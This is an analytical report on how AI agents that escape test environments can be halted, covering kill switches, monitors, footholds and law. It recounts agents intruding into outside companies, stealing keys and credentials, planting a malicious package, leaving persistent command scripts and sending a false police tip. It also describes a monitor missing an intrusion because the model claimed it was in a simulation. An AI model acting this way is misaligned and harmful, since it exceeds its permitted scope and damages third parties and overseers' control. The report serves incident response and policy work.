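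Attack-for-hire sites, which sell DDoS attacks by subscription, recovered even faster than most botnets. Some use botnets, while others bounce traffic off badly configured servers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of seizures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domain names of 48 sites, about half of those then active. Twenty-five came back under new names, half of them within 19 hours. On 5 May 2023, the authorities seized 11 sites, including nine they had seized before. All 11 came back, in a median time of 42 hours.

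The operators had learned from the first wave of seizures. The median time between registering a replacement domain name and getting the site running fell from eight hours after the first wave to two hours after the second. Fewer of the sites seized in the second wave had domain names registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily seize them.

The sites that came back after the first wave received 80 to 90% fewer visits than the seized sites had. Twenty-three operators never returned, and at least two offered their domains and code for sale or looked for other work. Britain's National Crime Agency had also set up fake attack sites to warn anyone who registered, and forum users became noticeably more worried about arrest.

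The total number of attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave but was back to normal within about six weeks, and the second wave had little visible effect. Part of the first drop may have been due to Christmas, when attacks often decline. The two largest sites, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that sites reported, survived both waves, and new sites replaced some of those that had gone. The finding of a short-lived effect carries more weight because some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets and had no obvious reason to understate the operation's success.

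Operators' responses also vary by botnet. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations for a year after takedown attempts in 2015, using download records from 12 million computers. They found both displacement, where operators move their activity elsewhere, and defiance, where they carry on or even step up their activity. Two of the operations relied heavily on other criminals' programs to install their malware, so taking down one botnet could leave its supply of new victims intact, much as TrickBot was still there to reinstall Emotet.

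### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent can build something that works just like a botnet, as OpenAI's agents did with their command script at Hugging Face. The script fetched its commands from a dataset that Hugging Face hosted, so Hugging Face could have cut the channel by deleting the command file. It could also have made a sinkhole by replacing the file with an empty one and recording which machines requested it. The script couldn't have fetched commands from anywhere else unless somebody changed it.

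A running agent is harder to cut off than a botnet because it can choose another channel. Researchers could calculate Conficker's domain names in advance because the program followed a formula, but no formula gives the next service an agent will use to store its notes. It might use a shared document, a comment on a code host or a draft in someone's mailbox. KimWolf's developers lost domain names in December 2025 and had a version with new backup channels running by early February. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board about a day after OpenAI restarted their tests on a cleaned server. KimWolf's developers had a harder job because their replacement had to work on devices around the world, but the agents didn't need a person to write and distribute an update.

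An agent can set up a new connection only if it already has a working one and tries to. The agents known to have noticed the July lockout didn't try.

It is also harder to tell whether a takedown of an agent has worked. Bots contact their command server regularly, so investigators can redirect that traffic to a sinkhole and count the bots that remain. An agent may not check in regularly, and if its traffic stops, it may have lost access, finished its task or moved to a service that nobody is monitoring.

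The comparison between botnets and AI agents holds best for what remains after the intruder is removed. Emotet returned through machines that were still infected with TrickBot, and KimWolf's rivals competed for devices that remained open. Likewise, the signing key that OpenAI's agents stole in July was still there for a later group to use. In each case, removing the intruder left an opening that others could use, even if they had no connection to the first.

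Cleaning up after an agent may be easier, though. Conficker lasted for years largely because its victims were ordinary computer owners who didn't know or didn't care that they were infected. An agent is more likely to have access to cloud services and code hosts, run by companies whose security staff can rebuild a machine or cancel a token without waiting for individual owners to act. But access through accounts and keys whose owners aren't paying attention could last as long as a Conficker infection.

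An uninstaller works on a botnet because every bot runs nearly the same program and accepts updates from the same place. The FBI could write one file for 700,000 computers. An agent may leave a different script on each machine, and some of its footholds, such as a copied password or an extra administrator account, aren't programs. Responders would then have to examine each system and decide what belongs there. One removal tool could still work if the agent has installed the same script everywhere, so responders should check for that first.

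The lessons from arrests also apply only partly to agents. If a criminal sets an agent to work, arresting that person may prevent a second attempt, as it may with a botnet. In the July case, nobody had ordered the intrusion, and the agents' developer wanted to help stop it once the company knew it was responsible. That is a much better position than facing an operator in a country that won't cooperate. But much of the lasting effect that Vu and colleagues measured came from people becoming afraid to continue or losing their customers. Seizing an agent's server won't deter the agent, though fear of prosecution could still make the people who deploy agents more careful.

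Botnet operators rebuild to make money, so human demand brought the attacks back within six weeks, whereas the July agents were trying to pass a test. When their runs ended they had no business to restore, but new agents given the same impossible tasks had the same reason to try. For this sort of agent, changing or withdrawing the task may do more to prevent a return than seizing servers. The six-week figure is a poor estimate of how long an agent would stay away, because it reflects how quickly people can organise and find customers.

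The difference that most helps defenders is that an AI agent may depend on a model that one company can switch off, whereas a traditional bot needs little computing power and runs on the device it has infected. The closest precedent is probably the handful of banks that handled spammers' payments, because an operator who loses a bank or a model provider can't replace it simply by renting another server.

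Botnet operators have begun to take on this dependence themselves. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that uses xAI's commercial model, Grok, to help it stay on infected computers. Grok chooses from a list of actions that the botnet's author wrote beforehand. If xAI blocked the account, Grok could no longer choose for the botnet, but the actions would still be in the program, and its author could have the program pick them by a fixed rule or connect it to another company's model.

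## Whether the developer's kill switch is enough

An AI agent relies on its model to choose every step, so it can't keep acting if the developer cuts off the model, whereas a botnet could continue with its prewritten actions. Some people therefore argue that the developer's kill switch is enough, and that revoking credentials and removing accounts is cleanup that can wait.

### The case for the switch

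An agent is harder to deal with than older malware because its model can read an error message and try something else, switch to a new channel when one closes, and write a script for a machine it has never encountered. Without the model, a stolen token does nothing by itself, and a script only repeats the same actions. Responders can then clean up what is left as they would with ordinary malware, without an intruder undoing their work. Botnets came back largely because their operators rebuilt them, which a halted model can't do.

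The developer can also act on its own computers without a court order or a reply from a foreign host. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much faster this can be. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. On 23 July it found transcripts in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had identified intrusions into three real organisations. It tried to contact them on 27 July, but three days later it still hadn't reached one of them.

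For the switch to be enough, five things have to be true:

1. The agent runs only on a model that its developer controls.
2. The developer learns in time that the agent is its own.
3. The switch reaches every running copy.
4. The agent's footholds do nothing without the model.
5. Nobody else, human or agent, picks up what is left.

### Models the developer doesn't run

In July, OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers even after taking over other people's. They had full control of a customer's container on Modal, and OpenAI says they used it to call other services with leaked credentials, forward requests, and pass results to public sites and to each other. The planning apparently stayed with the models at OpenAI. Anthropic likewise reports that in the three intrusions it found in July, Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment.

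This is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of what they could have done. Nobody was trying to switch them off at the time, so they did not need a second model.

An open-weight model has no kill switch, because existing copies still work even if its developer withdraws the file. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack, so these models can already do serious security work. A much weaker model may be enough for an attack when access is easy. In Ghifiardi's experiments, agents running on models with fewer than ten billion parameters used a leaked key to steal records.

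Most agents that run on open-weight models do so because a person chose the model. It is less certain whether an agent on a hosted model could set up a replacement for itself. It would have to rent or take over a sufficiently powerful computer, and one of Anthropic's incidents suggests that paying rent could be an obstacle. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious software package as part of a test, and needed a phone number to open an email account. According to Anthropic, it tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email provider and registered the account it needed to publish the package.

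An agent that hijacks a machine doesn't have to pay for it, but the machine must still be able to run the agent's model. The 41 Hugging Face worker machines that OpenAI's agents controlled processed datasets, which doesn't require the specialised chips that large models normally run on. This suggests that hardware would be an obstacle to running a large model, though a smaller one would need much less.

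Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could run it without its developer. Anthropic announced that it had introduced security measures alongside Claude Opus 4 to make the model's weights harder to steal, as thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*. Its risk report on the later Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight ways in which a model could cause catastrophic sabotage, including copying itself to external servers, according to the news site SOFX. Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

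After the July intrusion, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the research model and related models into restricted storage. It deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. This was a sensible precaution, since agents had gained administrator control over part of its research network. But restricting access to the originals would not have affected any copy that someone had already taken.

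If the original developer cuts an agent off, the agent's easiest way to continue is probably to switch to another company's model, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows already allow. The new provider has a kill switch too, but it has to discover the problem for itself, and the agent may look like an ordinary new customer.

An agent depends on a developer if it has only one hosted model available. It depends less if it or its deployer has an account with a second provider, and not at all if it runs on an open-weight model.

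### Learning whose agent it is

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page with a police form, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

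Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the day as the Wednesday before the story appeared. The tip probably did little harm, because the police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to an officer, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

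The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around a token or fee that protected data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the intrusions it had reported earlier, and says they had minimal impact. But some involved US government websites, and the false tip shows that an agent can act on an outside system for months without its developer knowing.

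Google's Gemini intruded into real companies' systems three times in May, during tests by Irregular, a security company. Irregular describes a notification in late July. The public learned of the intrusions in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recounts that Google had not announced them because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

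The delays in the main cases were:

| Agent | When it acted | When the discovery came | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | An alarm about other activity, then files in a stranger's account |
| Claude, three intrusions | From April | 24 July | A search that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an early version | January | August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
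| Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | A search of test logs |
| Gemini, three intrusions | May | Late July | The notification that Irregular describes |

In the cases at Anthropic and Google, the kill switch was useless because the test runs had finished long before anyone discovered what had happened. Anthropic's four intrusions involved runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A warning in the first hour could have prevented most of that activity, but one that came months later could only start a clean-up.

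Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept its own incident private, Anthropic might have taken even longer to look for one involving Claude.

Finding an incident afterwards can be difficult even when the developer has kept every transcript. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs, but it left out a group of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, including the January intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. The wider search found no other case as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. That is fairly reassuring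 about Anthropic's own tests, but the search didn't cover the many agents that customers run.

Whoever runs a test may notice a problem before the developer does. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and it went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August, so in this case the warning came from outside the developer.

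Developers argue that they can now detect such behaviour much sooner. OpenAI's software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has built a classifier that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

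Anthropic tested its monitors on the three intrusions it had studied most closely, and the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that examine transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the activity as harmless. A person reading the same transcript could make the same mistake, but the weakness matters in a system meant to catch an agent whose reasoning has gone wrong.

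These tests also look back at incidents the companies already understood. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring did worse in an earlier trial, where it missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten attempts at each and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were specially designed, so the results don't show how often the monitors would miss an ordinary accident. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably, which suggests that it doesn't yet rely on detection alone.

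An agent could also stop itself, without anyone else having to detect the attack. One of Anthropic's research models did this after it realised it had broken into a real company's system. But when Anthropic reran the model from points earlier in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to go without an outside control.

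### Reaching every copy

After identifying its agent, a developer has to find everywhere the model is running. The developer may be testing the model while also using it to write code for staff, answer customers and train its successor. It may also have several saved versions of the model, and other models derived from it. OpenAI missed one version of its research model for more than a week after it began shutting down that family of models.

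OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the test themselves. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the advice that on-call staff gave in June, when they traced an alert to a cyber test but let the test continue. The rule would have required a pause because the alert wasn't a false alarm. It could also have helped on 19 July. If the alert that day had paged staff immediately, they would have had to pause the tests within half an hour. Instead, they took more than five hours to start pausing them.

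A deadline works only if someone responds to the alert and can carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. It also plans company-wide halting tools that would let staff, for example, stop every run of one exercise without shutting down the model for customers. Axios reports that the eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Until those tools are finished, people still have to do part of the work of finding every copy.

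The problem is harder when an agent gains control of the machines its developer would use to stop it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over a cluster of the company's computers and had obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. They could have interfered with the response, though there is no sign that they tried to prevent a shutdown. OpenAI now tells organisations to assume that models may attack the control systems, and to use several independent controls. For a kill switch, that means running it on separate machines, with credentials that no agent can reach.

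Even so, a developer should be able to meet this condition for models on its own computers if it keeps a reliable list of them, because it has the right to search every machine without another company's permission. The switch still can't stop models that run elsewhere, and OpenAI's new procedures don't change that.

### Footholds that work without the model

Nadia's nightly job and the command script that OpenAI's agents left at Hugging Face are the simplest reasons to doubt that stopping the model stops everything.

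The Mythos 5 incident is a more complicated example because only part of the attack needed the model. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded it and ran its code without anyone at Anthropic having to do anything. One of them was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude then used them to enter the company's database.

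If Anthropic had halted Claude just after the upload, the package would still have reached the scanner and stolen the credentials. Unless someone else had found the credentials, the switch would have prevented the most serious step, which was using them to break into the database.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which supports the argument that what an agent leaves behind is often ordinary malware. But the 15 systems had already run it, and the security company needed new credentials. OpenAI's 30-minute deadlines would also have been a little slow here, because staff might receive an alert after half an hour and take another half hour to decide, and the package would have been gone by then.

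Someone else's software can activate some footholds after the agent has been stopped. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted program package in Artifactory's storage with one of their own, under the same name. A test machine that later requested the trusted package could have received the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Stopping the agents would have left the false package in place, and a machine that restarted weeks later could have run it.

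Defenders of the switch can reply that none of these footholds adapts. Once someone deletes the package or disables the job, it won't come back in a different form. That makes cleanup much easier, but a job that publishes faulty software every night can do a great deal of damage before anyone disables it.

### Who picks up what is left

The last condition is the hardest for a developer to check, because it depends on people and programs the developer may not know about. In July, for example, agents running on one OpenAI model reused a signing key that agents running on another had stolen.

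Outsiders could also have used some of what the agents left behind. During the 19 July intrusion, agents created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside a network. This could have exposed part of OpenAI's research system to anyone who found them. The agents had also sent the Artifactory signing key to an outside site. Switching off the models would not have stopped a criminal who found the load balancers or the key before OpenAI cleaned up.

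Criminals search for leaked credentials, and botnet operators compete for devices that someone else has already broken into. A stranger may still be unlikely to find a particular file in a forgotten account, and some of the July agents encrypted what they stored in public, which would have protected it from a casual visitor.

Other agents may be especially likely to find what a halted agent left behind. Agents given the same task search the same places, and agents that use the same shared service can read whatever earlier ones left there. A developer that halts a test, changes the model and restarts on the old machines is therefore especially at risk of having the new agents resume the old ones' work. Cleaning the machines before restarting is as important as halting the test.

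### Three agents and one switch

Suppose Nadia has one of three agents, and someone discovers at noon that it is doing harm. If the agent has a developer that runs the model, the developer halts the agent immediately.

| Agent | What the switch stops | What can continue | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a one-hour token | Every new decision, and normally every new request | A request already under way, or use of a copied token until it expires | Usually nobody, though the office should cancel the token |
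| Hosted model with a scheduled job | New decisions, and changes to the job | The job, on its existing timetable | The office or the code host |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Nothing | The agent | The cloud company, or whoever controls the server |

The kill switch works best on an agent that has a one-hour token, has no refresh token, and has left no jobs or accounts behind. If the developer uses the switch at noon, the agent stops making requests and its token expires by one o'clock. Very little can happen in between unless somebody copied the token. The office may still have to repair what the agent did that morning, but it doesn't have to track down the agent's access on other companies' systems.

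The developer's kill switch halts the agent but doesn't stop a scheduled job from running. If the halt comes at noon, a job set for two in the morning will run 14 hours later, and a job set for every five minutes, the shortest interval GitHub allows, will run 168 times by then. Someone has to disable the job at the code host, and the model's developer can't do that for the office.

The switch still makes the office's work much easier. While the model is running, an agent that notices the missing job could recreate it, perhaps under another name. Once the model has stopped, the job stays disabled unless a person or another agent restores it. Halting the model and then removing the footholds is therefore better than doing either alone.

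The third agent runs on weights that Nadia, or perhaps an earlier agent, downloaded to a rented server. The company that trained the model may not know the agent exists, and it has no connection to the server to cut. If the cloud company can identify the server, it can shut it down in minutes. If the agent has credentials for a second server, it may already be running there, and responders would need the same help from another company. If the agent also sends difficult questions to a hosted model, that model's developer can refuse them, but the agent can still act using its downloaded model.

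None of the three results depends on an agent trying to avoid being stopped. An ordinary assistant that set up a job at its user's request can leave the same problem as an agent that broke into the code host.

### Kill-switch products and licensed chips

Software companies now sell deployers controls with names like "Agent Kill Switch". That is the name of a product from MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce. It works at a model proxy, a gateway through which a company's agents send their requests to a language model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how an administrator uses it:

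1. The company gives each agent its own identity and attaches two sets of rules to the gateway, one for detecting bad behaviour and one for blocking agents.
2. The detection rules flag an agent that, for example, leaks personal information or tries to gain extra rights.
3. An administrator reads the record and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The product never does this by itself.
4. The gateway then refuses requests from that agent's identity. The administrator can reverse the decision later.

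The block cuts off the agent's access to the model through that gateway. It doesn't cancel tokens at a mail service or disable a job at a code host. The company has to add the blocking rules to every gateway it wants to protect, and the rules don't affect an agent that reaches a model by another route. MuleSoft supports the feature only on gateways that customers manage themselves. An unregistered agent may have no identity of its own for the gateway to block.

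Axios describes the product more broadly, saying it also blocks the credentials an agent needs and can halt a single request, a session or a whole company's account. It quotes the vendor's promise that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." MuleSoft's instructions describe only the loss of access to models, so a customer shouldn't assume that the button revokes anything elsewhere. A company could reasonably combine MuleSoft's feature with Okta's kill switch, which blocks new login tokens, but would still need to deal with jobs and accounts on other platforms.

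Licensed chips would cut off the computing power that runs a model. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. According to Axios, the institute calls this an operating licence. If nobody renewed the licence, the chip would stop running, and so would any model on it. In principle, this could stop an open-weight or stolen model on a server whose owner refused to help, which no developer's kill switch can do.

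The proposal depends on chips that are not yet secure enough. The institute says versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the controls. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. Chips sold without it would keep working, and some small models can run on ordinary processors that the proposal wouldn't cover.

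To stop one agent this way, someone would also have to know which chips it was using. Refusing a licence would halt everything else on those chips, including other customers' work. It would also not affect Nadia's nightly job.

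## Who may order a stop, and who must carry it out

Suppose the developer of Nadia's agent learns that the agent has opened the account with the testing service. The developer can halt the model at once, but it can't lawfully log in to the testing service and delete the account, even if the password is in the agent's transcript. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for a company cleaning up after its agent. The testing service can close the account but doesn't know about the nightly job at the code host. A judge could order all three companies to act, but only if they are within the court's jurisdiction and somebody has worked out which companies to name.

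Existing law barely addresses who may order a stop and who must carry it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, though a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026.

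New legal powers would solve only part of the problem. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, nobody stopped the system. Somebody could often have intervened in cases of fraud, deepfakes and other harms from information but lacked clear legal authority, while in cases involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical means. The incidents come from a public database, so they may not be typical, but the result fits the July case, where OpenAI had the authority to halt its own models but didn't know it needed to.

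### The legal routes

Contract terms are usually the quickest way to stop an agent because nobody has to go to court. GitHub's terms allow it to suspend Nadia's account, and an agent developer's terms normally allow the developer to cut off a customer. The main weakness of a contract is that it binds only the parties to it, and usually permits a company to act without requiring it to. If an agent hides files in a stranger's storage account, the agent's developer may have no contract with either the stranger or the storage company.

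Nadia can also withdraw the authority she gave the agent. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, a principal can normally end an agent's authority at any time. But a third party who hasn't heard about the withdrawal may still be able to hold the principal to what the agent does next, so Nadia would have to notify the companies the agent deals with to protect the office. The law generally treats software as a tool of the person or company using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

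*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes joining this legal withdrawal to a technical one. A registry would tie each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Software would check the agent's acts, as they happen, against a machine-readable legal document that sets out its authority. The paper calls revocation a "legal kill switch" because it extinguishes that authority. In principle, the agent's next act would then fail the check at every company using the system.

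The check works only at companies that run it. An agent using Nadia's token at a code host outside the scheme would still get in, and an agent that nobody registered has no entry to cancel. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, but until registration is common, a platform that did so would turn away many legitimate ones.

A withdrawal must also come from someone authorized to order it. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If a stop procedure accepted orders from anyone, a company could easily use it to sabotage a competitor.

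If a company won't cooperate, someone can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Microsoft used one against the TrickBot botnet in 2020. American judges can grant a temporary order quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the applicant must still gather evidence and identify what the order should cover. An agent could probably open new accounts faster than lawyers could add them to an order.

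Police can use seizure and search warrants when they suspect a crime, as the FBI did against Moobot. Since 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue a single warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in several court districts, provided the damaged machines are in at least five. The main objection is that police enter computers belonging to innocent people, who may learn of it only afterwards. On a company's server, deleting an agent's files could also damage the company's own files.

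Police usually need a foreign government's help to act outside their own country. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty with more than 80 member countries, requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours. One member can ask another to preserve data quickly while a formal request for it goes through. Cooperation can work well with preparation, as in the March 2026 action against four botnets. But formal requests often take months, and preserving data doesn't stop a program from running. Russia isn't a member, so the treaty wouldn't have helped with the KimWolf servers that researchers traced to Saint Petersburg.

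### Orders from a government agency

Some agencies can order a stop without going to court first. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez recounts that the government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the need for the order. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

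The order shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly, even from hundreds of millions of users. But it was an export-control measure and covered only access to the models, not anything an agent might have left on other platforms.

Aviation regulators have a more complete procedure. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The regulator later specified the repairs and other changes each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez argues that AI law needs a similar sequence, from detection to a conditional restart.

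Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Perez also proposes an emergency power to order infrastructure providers, including cloud companies, to stop an agent. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. A second set of measures would prepare for stops that fail or come too late.

The strongest argument against the emergency power is that it could stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government replaced it with a second order to the same effect. Permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to shut down a cloud region because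 of one agent could similarly harm thousands of uninvolved customers. A strict time limit would reduce the danger. US environmental regulators can issue some emergency orders themselves when a lawsuit isn't practicable, but only for up to 60 days.

Even a correct order can do harm if the people carrying it out know about only one part of the system. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as the railway's instructions directed. But the locomotive had been maintaining the pressure in the train's air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with new rules for securing a train after it has stopped. Before shutting down an agent's server, responders should find out what else depends on it and what will start when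 it shuts down.

### Duties to report

Laws in California, New York and the EU require some developers to tell a government about serious incidents, or soon will:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
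| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

A voluntary code of practice specifies the EU deadline for reporting incidents. A company that follows it has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

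None of these rules expressly requires a developer to warn the platforms its agent has entered. A government office could pass the warning on, but that adds a step when a platform may need to cancel a token within minutes. The deadlines also start only once the developer knows about the incident. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the link, so a reporting deadline would have saved no time. But Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it.

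California's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. If an agent quietly kept a working token for a small company's mailbox, that would probably not meet the definition, even though the company would want to know about it.

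The platform may have its own duties. EU data-protection law, for example, generally requires a company to report a breach of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours. This requirement doesn't help a platform that hasn't noticed the breach, like the two companies that learned from Anthropic that Claude had been in their systems.

Requiring developers to warn affected platforms directly would be a modest addition to these laws. A developer could be given 24 hours to send each platform the times, accounts and credentials involved, even if the investigation wasn't finished. Some early warnings would be wrong, and a badly protected warning could reveal a flaw before the platform had fixed it. Those risks are good reasons to send warnings privately and mark what is uncertain, but they don't justify waiting until everything is known.

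### The White House Accord and California's lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, focused on internal controls and independent audits.

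The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration, which now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the deadlines:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
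- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Neither date has arrived, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A good monitoring team could help a developer recognise its own agent sooner, and an auditor could test whether the developer can find and halt every running copy of a model. But none of the dated commitments requires a company to warn a platform or help remove an agent's footholds there. Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face, which run platforms where an agent might leave a foothold, aren't among the six companies.

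California is seeking binding court orders. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July intrusion and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the intrusion was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

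California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning harm to rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. A different way of counting could lead to a much larger sum, but the orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

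According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint doesn't establish how many of the others reached outside systems, but it does mention a few dozen messages in which OpenAI described some security incidents to outsiders. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the full set of incidents.

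OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with the attorney general. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

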